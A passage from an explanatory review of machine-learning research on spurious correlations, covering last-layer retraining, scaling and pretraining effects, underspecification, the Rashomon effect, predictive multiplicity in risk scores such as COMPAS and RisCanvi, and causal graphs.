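Retraining also depends heavily on the balanced set in step 3. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. But Hill, LaBonte and colleagues found no improvement over ERM when the held-out and training data had the same balance of groups (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025). They traced the earlier gains to procedures that balanced the groups indirectly, such as giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong.

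### What pretraining contributes

The network in the Waterbirds experiment had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned about birds there. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, checked this by leaving out the training on Waterbirds and fitting only a new last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they also trained the other layers on Waterbirds.

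A larger network was pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. It reached 94.0% without any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. A ResNet-50 with no pretraining did poorly. Waterbirds is therefore a weak test of whether a network can learn a core feature while a shortcut is available. Other datasets provide better evidence. On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, training improved the retrained accuracy of every model, and the networks trained on digits paired with other pictures had no pretraining.

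Izmailov and colleagues also found that a method that focuses on the worst group throughout training mainly improves the last layer. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, against 68.8% for ERM. After they retrained the last layer of both models, its accuracy was 90.0% and ERM's was 91.1%.

### When the core feature is noisy

In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label more reliably than the background does. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) studied what happens when the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one.

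In a simplified version of their model, the network has to predict a number $y$. The core feature $u$ differs from $y$ by random noise with variance $\eta_c^2$, and the spurious feature $v$ differs from it by independent noise with variance $\eta_s^2$. If the network predicts $\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v$, its average squared error is

$$\alpha^2\eta_c^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\eta_s^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

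The core feature gets 80% of the weight if the spurious noise has twice the standard deviation of the core noise, and 20% if the spurious noise has half the standard deviation.

Retraining the last layer can amplify a weak core feature. But a network with limited capacity mixes the core and spurious features in the same internal units, so amplifying the core feature also amplifies noise from the spurious one. For a two-layer linear network, Ye and colleagues proved that when the core noise $\eta_c$ is smaller than the spurious noise $\eta_s$, the error after retraining approaches at most $1 + \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the lowest possible error. When the core noise is larger, the error can remain far above the minimum.

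They tested this on Waterbirds by giving some birds the wrong label, while the background still disagreed with the label in 5% of the images. With correct labels, training on Waterbirds raised the worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.8 percentage points, compared with using the pretrained network as it was. With 10% wrong labels, training lowered it by 5.5 points. The harm began at 6%, just above the noise level of the background, as the theory predicts. (Because wrong labels make the usual four groups unreliable, the researchers compared only two, one for each background.)

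Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps a compressed copy of the pretrained representation and trains a second copy of the network alongside it, so that the new last layer can use both. With 10% of labels wrong, this scored 92.4%, against 87.6% for ordinary training followed by retraining. But the frozen representation alone scored 93.1%, so the benefit seems to come from preserving what the network had learned about birds on ImageNet. The method would probably help less if the network had not already learned the core feature in pretraining.

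### Separate neurons for core and spurious features

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked the two kinds of feature during training. Their inputs were strings of $+1$s and $-1$s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten of these numbers. The spurious feature was the product of four others, which is much easier for a network to learn because it involves fewer numbers. The two products agreed in 90% of the examples.

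The network, which had 100 hidden neurons, learned the four-number product first. Later, some neurons developed large weights on the ten core inputs, while others kept their large weights on the spurious ones. These spurious neurons persisted even after the network had learned the core feature, and faded only when the correlation was weak, at around 60% agreement. Retraining the last layer on balanced data worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious neurons.

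The researchers also calculated how much the shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. Let $\lambda$ be the share of examples in which the two features agree. Once the network makes the best possible predictions from the spurious feature alone, each example that fits the shortcut affects the weights in proportion to $1-\lambda$, and each exception in proportion to $\lambda$. The average effect is

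$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

When the core and spurious features agree in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, the core feature receives $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the training signal it would receive without a spurious correlation. That is 36% of the signal at 90% agreement and 4% at 99%. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network still learned the core feature at 99% agreement, but with limited data, slower learning led to worse results.

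The split into two kinds of neuron is harder to confirm in image networks, because no one can look up which inputs belong to which feature. Qiu and colleagues instead trained one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious one. Few neurons had large weights in both, which suggests a similar split. Their calculation assumes that the split is complete, but they note that core and spurious features may overlap in real data.

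### More parameters or better pretraining?

If networks often learn the core feature but underuse it, making them larger might help or might give them more capacity to learn shortcuts. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the number of parameters and kept the training data fixed. With plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, so they gave each group equal total weight in the loss. With this reweighting, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on CelebA. Worst-group error rose above 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training image, although average error fell.

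Their explanation is that a large network can follow the shortcut and memorize the exceptions, while a small one has to find a rule that covers them. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background would have to memorize about 240 exceptions. A network that relies on the bird would have to memorize more than that if the bird is hard to recognize in more than 240 images. In simulations, extra parameters did harm only when exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the core feature. When all groups were the same size, larger models did better.

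Results were more encouraging for pretrained language models. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained several such models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, the test set that exposes the word-overlap shortcut. The base models have about 110 million parameters and the large ones about 340 million. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT.

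| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pretrained | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Random guessing would score 50% on HANS. Both size and pretraining helped, and the base model gained more from ten times as much text than from three times as many parameters. RoBERTa's text was also more varied, including web pages and news as well as books, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data.

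Pretrained models still needed counterexamples in the training data to learn the right rule. Tu and colleagues counted 727 MultiNLI examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, more than McCoy and colleagues had counted. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment examples with the most word overlap, up to 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect.

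The models also needed longer training to learn from the exceptions. Accuracy on MultiNLI leveled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the i.i.d. score leveled off would have lost much of the improvement on HANS.

On a harder test, in which swapping words changes a question's meaning, pretraining hardly helped. The training set had only 247 comparable exceptions, and the test sentences were longer and more complex. Accuracy rose slowly when the researchers trained models directly on sentences like those in the test, but quickly reached 100% when they trained models on HANS examples.

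These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because a larger pretrained model has more room to memorize but has also learned more about language, which probably makes the right rule easier to learn from a few exceptions. In both sets of results, the number of exceptions in the training data matters a great deal.

### More data and better data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models label an image by choosing the caption that fits it best, without training on the task. The study used ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars in which the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are spurious features.

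The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a larger value of one quantity always goes with a larger value of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose in 12 and fell in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 percentage points. The changes were erratic, and one model family went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as size increased. These results give no reason to expect larger models to do better on UrbanCars, but they don't establish that increasing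 size makes models worse.

The number of parameters correlated more strongly with accuracy when both spurious features matched the car (0.52) than when both conflicted with it (0.16). The correlation between the number of training images and accuracy was about the same in both cases. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context matches the object.

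They also credit careful selection of training data with gains of up to 25 points. That figure compares the average UrbanCars score of models trained on one curated collection (78.7%) with that of models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size (54.1%), but the models also differed in architecture. Other pairs of collections show less benefit from selection. With about a billion images, models trained on a filtered collection and on an unfiltered one from the same source both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on the filtered collection scored much higher on ImageNet and CelebA.

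### SpuriVerse

Tests such as UrbanCars require researchers to choose the spurious feature in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead began with 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, a model might say it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the image shows the sun shining.

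The researchers then generated images with and without each suspected cue. They kept a pattern only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 patterns, each with one real photograph and ten generated images containing the cue. The table shows results for some of the 15 models they tested, with results on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks for comparison.

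| Model | Real photographs with cue | Generated images with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than random guessing on the real photographs, and the best score was 37.9%. But the researchers selected these questions because GPT-4o got them wrong, so its score is low by design, and models with similar weaknesses would also do badly. The scores show that the models share many misleading associations, but do not measure how often such associations cause errors in ordinary use. They also do not show a clear effect of model size, because with 124 photographs, differences of a few points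 could easily be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

Telling the models to watch for misleading cues helped. On the real photographs, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% and hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary questions. Asking it to reason step by step helped less.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the generated images for most of the patterns, then tested them on photographs of patterns left out of training. Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, and Llama's from 41.6% to 80.0%. But on ordinary questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, and Llama's from 73.4% to 56.8%. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data reduced both the gain and the loss.

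The researchers interpret the gain as evidence of a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and the loss as a sign that the models normally rely on shortcuts to do well. Another shortcut, preferring option B, may explain part of both changes. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) points out that more than 60% of SpuriVerse's correct answers are option B. A model could gain accuracy just by learning to prefer B, but it would then lose accuracy on questions whose answers are spread more evenly. Shuffling the options before fine-tuning would test this explanation.

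### Newer vision-language models

Results from late 2025 and 2026 suggest that scale helps with some of these failures but not reliably with others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-VL answered as if it had seen the right image when the image was blank or wrong. With blank images, the rate fell from 73.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 36.5% for the 72-billion-parameter model. With a wrong image of a similar kind, it fell only from 37.5% to 30.2%.

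*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested whether models could read software diagrams whose arrows contradicted common knowledge. On one version of the test, larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones, while larger InternVL3.5 models did worse. On a harder version, most of the larger open models scored below those with 2 billion parameters.

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that recent models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be much more susceptible to spurious correlations than earlier ones such as LLaVA-NeXT, and attributes this to their larger training sets. That explanation is doubtful because these models differ in many other ways, and because among the 194 CLIP-type models, those trained on more data tended to have better worst-group accuracy.

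Larger models rarely do clearly worse than smaller ones on standard benchmarks. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared larger and smaller versions of 19 open models on many types of question. The smaller version answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, and some of these differences are probably due to chance. But the benchmarks do not separate questions with misleading cues from the rest, so a larger model could do worse on those questions without the scores showing it.

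## Why do equally accurate models behave differently?

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and settings can score equally well on an i.i.d. test but rely on different cues. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the cause underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equal i.i.d. test scores but different behavior under shift. Inductive biases make some of these models more likely than others, but which one training returns can also depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

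D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best i.i.d. predictor must use the spurious feature. In their example of a structural conflict, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have based that judgment on information missing from the photograph, so a network that ignored the ink would do worse on an i.i.d. test. In an underspecified problem, some model ignores the spurious feature and scores as well as any other, but training may not produce it. Steering training towards that model need not reduce i.i.d. accuracy.

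Retraining with new seeds helps distinguish structural conflict from underspecification. In a structural conflict, every copy should fail in the same way, so copies that fail to different degrees are evidence of underspecification. Identical failures are harder to interpret, because a strong inductive bias can lead every copy to the same shortcut even when a better rule fits the data equally well, as probably happened with the stars and moons.

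### One outbreak, two forecasts

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{I}{N}S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{I}{N}S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. We can estimate $\beta - 1/D$ from early case counts, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. The table compares two diseases with the same early growth.

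| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$, per day | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Infectious period $D$, in days | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth $\beta - 1/D$, per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| People infected by each early case, $\beta D$ | 2 | 1.2 |
| Share of population infected at the peak | 15.3% | 1.5% |

In both cases, infections double about every seven days at first. The peak comes when each case infects exactly one other person, at $S = N/(\beta D)$. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the number of infections for any $S$, and therefore the height of the peak:

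$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

A hospital planner would need to know which disease was spreading, but a model fitted to data from the first few weeks could return either. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early infections by gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$. Counting the early cases more carefully would hardly help, so epidemiologists use outside evidence, such as studies of how the virus develops in patients, to help determine $D$.

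The same ambiguity arises in any model with more parameters than data points. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two such networks with independently drawn random weights have the same i.i.d. error. But a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, can triple its error while hardly changing the other's.

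### Same accuracy, different weaknesses

To look for underspecification, the researchers retrained networks with small arbitrary changes and gave them stress tests, each of which measures a particular behavior that an i.i.d. test does not. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying only the seed and how they set the new weights. The table gives the mean accuracy on each test, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar kinds of objects in varied positions and settings.

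| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s' scores varied by 0.11 points on unaltered images and by about twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best ImageNet score would not have helped much, because that score was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the corrupted images.

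However, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' average accuracy by 56 points, and the standard deviation across copies was only 2.4 points, so no copy can have avoided most of that loss. Most of it must come from something the networks share. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the optimizer or batch size, would reveal a wider range of behavior.

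Models with similar average accuracy can also give different answers for the same images. The ResNet-50s were almost equally accurate on ObjectNet, but two of them disagreed on 51% of its images on average, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Some disagreement on ObjectNet is unavoidable, because networks that misclassify three quarters of the images can get them wrong in many different ways.

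Linear models have the same problem. The researchers built 1,000 genetic risk scores for predicting eye pressure, using mainly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which one affects eye pressure. The usual practice is to group such variants and keep one from each group, and the researchers varied which one they kept. A variant that doesn't affect eye pressure itself is a good substitute for the one that does only where the two still occur together. The resulting scores were about equally accurate for British participants, but their accuracy varied much more for others, and a score's rank on British data barely predicted its rank on the other participants (correlation 0.135). A standard tool for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on British data and no better on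 the rest.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model BERT with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a standard test of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers then tested the models on sentences where other words settled whom "he" or "she" referred to, and measured how closely each model's answers followed the share of women in various professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. More accurate models did not have noticeably stronger stereotypes, so a developer could choose a less biased copy without losing accuracy. Fine-tuned models that shared a pretrained copy tended to have similar biases, so anyone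 who builds on a public model may inherit biases that arose by chance during pretraining.

In another case, removing a doubtful cue did not hurt performance. The model predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. Staff order most blood tests as a morning routine and extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring, so the time of a test partly reflects how the hospital works. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed test results not directly relevant to the diagnosis. On the altered records, the 15 versions of the model did worse and their scores varied more. The alterations also changed the predictions of two versions that differed only in their random seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A version trained without the timestamps matched the original i.i.d. performance.

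### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew well before deep learning that equally accurate models can differ. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from 30 variables, and many of the resulting equations may have an error within 1% of the lowest, yet each suggests a different set of important variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

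Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \}.$$

A model's reliance on a variable can be measured by scrambling that variable across people and dividing the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and higher ratios mean more. The lowest and highest ratios among all the good models, known as the Rashomon set, show how much reliance varies between them. For a spurious feature, the lowest ratio helps distinguish the two kinds of failure. It is well above 1 in a structural conflict, where every good model needs the feature, and close to 1 if some good model can do without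 it.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not see its formula, so they studied models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and variables standing in for them were probably not the main factors. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relied on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

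### How many people get conflicting predictions?

When the models in a Rashomon set disagree about individual cases, researchers speak of predictive multiplicity. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to a single competing model. For $n$ people and a baseline classifier $h_0$,

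$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise.

A classifier's error rate limits its discrepancy. Suppose two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question about 100 people and each is wrong about 10. Whenever they disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. If they are wrong about the same 10 people, they never disagree. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 20. In general, if the baseline has error rate $e$ and its competitors at most $e + \epsilon$,

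$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2e + \epsilon.$$

Ambiguity can be much higher. If ten classifiers were each wrong about a different tenth of the people, everyone would get conflicting predictions even though each classifier is 90% accurate.

Marx and colleagues calculated discrepancy and ambiguity for linear classifiers that predict rearrest from COMPAS data. The best classifier was wrong about a third of the time. Among competitors with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Predictions of violent crime depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people.

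These figures are worst cases, because ambiguity counts a person if even one good model disagrees, including a model that nobody would have trained. Among 1,100 classifiers from a standard training method, ambiguity on the COMPAS data was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. Retraining a model a few times can therefore miss much of the possible disagreement.

Models that make the same yes-or-no decisions can also disagree about risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two classifiers make the same decision in every case, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. The difference would matter to anyone who uses the score itself.

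Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found more agreement between models in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. They trained simple scoring systems on records of past releases and collected 78 with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two randomly chosen systems gave the same prediction for 91% of people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of those people.

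The models mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people near the cut-off, although they gave quite different weights to the same facts. They could have agreed far less often. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person, so total disagreement is greatest when errors are spread evenly across people. If 78 models were each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the researchers' initial models, two of them might agree only 54% of the time.

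The 91% figure overstates the contrast with COMPAS. Ambiguity, the share of people about whom at least two models disagree, is about 30% in Catalonia and 44% in the COMPAS data. The 78 models also came from a search for fair models rather than for disagreement, so other good models might conflict more. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements narrowed the range. For example, signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's score.

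A more informative measure would count how many models disagree about each person. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose the conflict ratio,

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of good models that answer no and yes. It is 0 when all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

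The researchers compared ways to estimate this ratio on artificial data in which half of the points had random labels, so models should have split evenly on them. Training 200 decision trees on random resamples of the data found most of the conflict, while training 10,000 with different settings on the same data missed much of it. Studies that change only the seed may therefore underestimate multiplicity. The test also shows that conflict can indicate that an outcome is unpredictable, since no model could have predicted the random labels better than chance.

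### Is it unfair to depend on the choice of model?

A person refused a loan can reasonably object if an equally accurate model would have approved it, and the lender cannot defend the refusal by pointing to its model's accuracy. Marx and colleagues argue that developers should report multiplicity as they report test error, and that people should have a say in the choice of model when it affects the predictions made about them.

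Frohnapfel and colleagues interpret European law as already giving some support to this complaint. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 11 and an annex require technical documentation that covers accuracy "for specific persons", and Article 13 requires similar information for the organizations that use the system, where appropriate. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers supply a tool for calculating conflict ratios, so that a user can refer disputed cases to a person. The Act does not require this tool, and it gives no criteria for choosing the "specific persons". The duties are not yet in force, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

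Making every model agree could cause a different harm. If all employers used the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejected would be rejected everywhere. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) describes a proposal by Gur-Arieh and Lee to prefer consistency when a question is factual or only one organization decides, and diversity when the question involves values or several organizations decide. By this standard, a prison service should be consistent, while a job market may benefit from disagreement. The paper also shows that developers can easily change the amount of disagreement without noticing. In data for predicting income, changing how missing values were filled in raised ambiguity, a measure of this disagreement, from 14% to 24%.

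Multiplicity also has a benefit, because a developer can choose among equally accurate models for simplicity or fairness with little or no loss of accuracy. Singh and Castillo's results illustrate this. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The researchers compared CatBoost with their simple scoring systems on the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people who reoffended and on people who did not.

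| | CatBoost | Simple scoring system | Lowest score from 78 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 46.6% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed | 12.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap between groups in wrongful flags, in points | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The simple system was about as accurate as CatBoost, and prison staff could read and check it. Its advantage in fairness is less certain, because its gap between groups on the training data was 30.1 points, larger than CatBoost's 17.8. Fairness can be underspecified too, so a model that treats groups alike in one dataset may not do so in another.

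The last column shows Singh and Castillo's proposal for dealing with arbitrariness, which is to give each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems assigns. They base this on the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favor. Compared with the single simple system, the policy wrongly flagged far fewer people but missed nearly twice as many reoffenders. Its higher overall accuracy should be read with caution, because the systems probably flagged too many people to begin with. The researchers report that about 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data. Raising a single system's cut-off might achieve much the same result.

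### Averaging and reconciling models

The usual response to multiplicity is to train several models and average their predictions or take a majority vote. Breiman recommended this as "one possible fix". It often improves accuracy and stability, and it makes a decision depend less on one arbitrary seed.

Taking a majority vote of a few models does not remove the arbitrariness, however, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. Suppose a person is near the cut-off, and 60% of all good models would classify them as low risk. Two models picked at random disagree about that person 48% of the time. Two majority votes of five models each disagree 43% of the time, and two votes of 101 models each still disagree about 4% of the time.

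A majority vote also gives the same answer whether the models were unanimous or almost evenly split, so anyone who sees only the final decision cannot tell how close the vote was. Banerjee and colleagues choose which cases an expert should review based on the size of the majority and how much each model's prediction changes when they slightly alter the input. In their experiments, far fewer wrong predictions went unchecked than when they audited a single model, with a moderate increase in the number of reviews. But the models can all agree on a wrong answer, and then neither the vote nor the measure of agreement gives any warning.

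Another approach is to correct the models until they agree. If two models give the same group of people very different risks, at least one must be wrong about the group, and the recorded outcomes can show which. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) turn this idea into a procedure:

1. Find the two models that disagree most on held-out data.
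2. Collect the cases on which one model's prediction is well above the other's.
3. Check which model is less accurate on those cases.
4. Move its predictions towards both the true outcomes and the average of all the models, and keep the change only if accuracy does not suffer.
5. Apply the same correction to new cases on which the two models disagree in the same way, then repeat.

This often reduced disagreement almost to zero while keeping accuracy competitive. Part of the agreement follows automatically from the procedure, which moves predictions towards the models' average. The procedure also cannot find errors that all the models share, so Haghighat and colleagues add a step that corrects each model where its predictions are consistently too high or too low for similar people. A further, more questionable step treats people whose outcomes contradict the models' average prediction as outliers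 and changes their recorded outcomes. Some of those records may be mistakes, but others will be accurate records of people whose outcomes differed from the prediction.

Averaging is even less suitable when the models represent different explanations. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) compares it to averaging contradictory causal theories that fit the same observations, which rarely gives the right answer. In the epidemic example, the average of the two forecast peaks is about 8% of the population, which is wrong for both diseases. D'Amour and colleagues also found that an averaged model could do worse on a stress test than the best individual model in the average. D'Amour recommends stating requirements as stress tests, building in knowledge of the subject and collecting better data. For the epidemic, measuring how long patients stay infectious would show which forecast to use.

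## Which correlations survive a change of conditions?

Outside knowledge can help with shortcuts, as it can with epidemic forecasts. Someone who knows what causes what can often tell which correlations will no longer hold under new conditions.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable also has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines an intervention as replacing one or more of these equations while leaving the others unchanged.

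Setting a variable is different from observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the example of a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, and both make the pavement slippery. Suppose half of all days are in a dry season, when the sprinkler runs on 80% of days and it rains on 10%. On the other days, the sprinkler runs 20% of the time and it rains 50% of the time. If the farmer sees the sprinkler running, it is probably the dry season, and the chance of rain is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 18\%$. If the farmer switches it on whatever the season, the chance of rain is the overall average:

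$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{on}) = 0.18, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{on})) = 0.30.$$

The $do$ marks an intervention, which here removes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler.

Many distribution shifts are interventions in this sense. A new X-ray scanner changes the equation that turns a patient's body into an image, but not the equations that determine who gets ill. A correlation survives the shift if it depends only on equations that stay the same.

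### Correlations without causation

Two variables can correlate because they share a common cause. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, suggest that people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing. Books would then get more positive reviews and more "helpful" votes. Positive wording would predict helpful votes even if readers did not care about tone, but it would not predict them on a site that sold only books. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the same kind of explanation for the correlation between ducks and water backgrounds in images, since the bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and its label.

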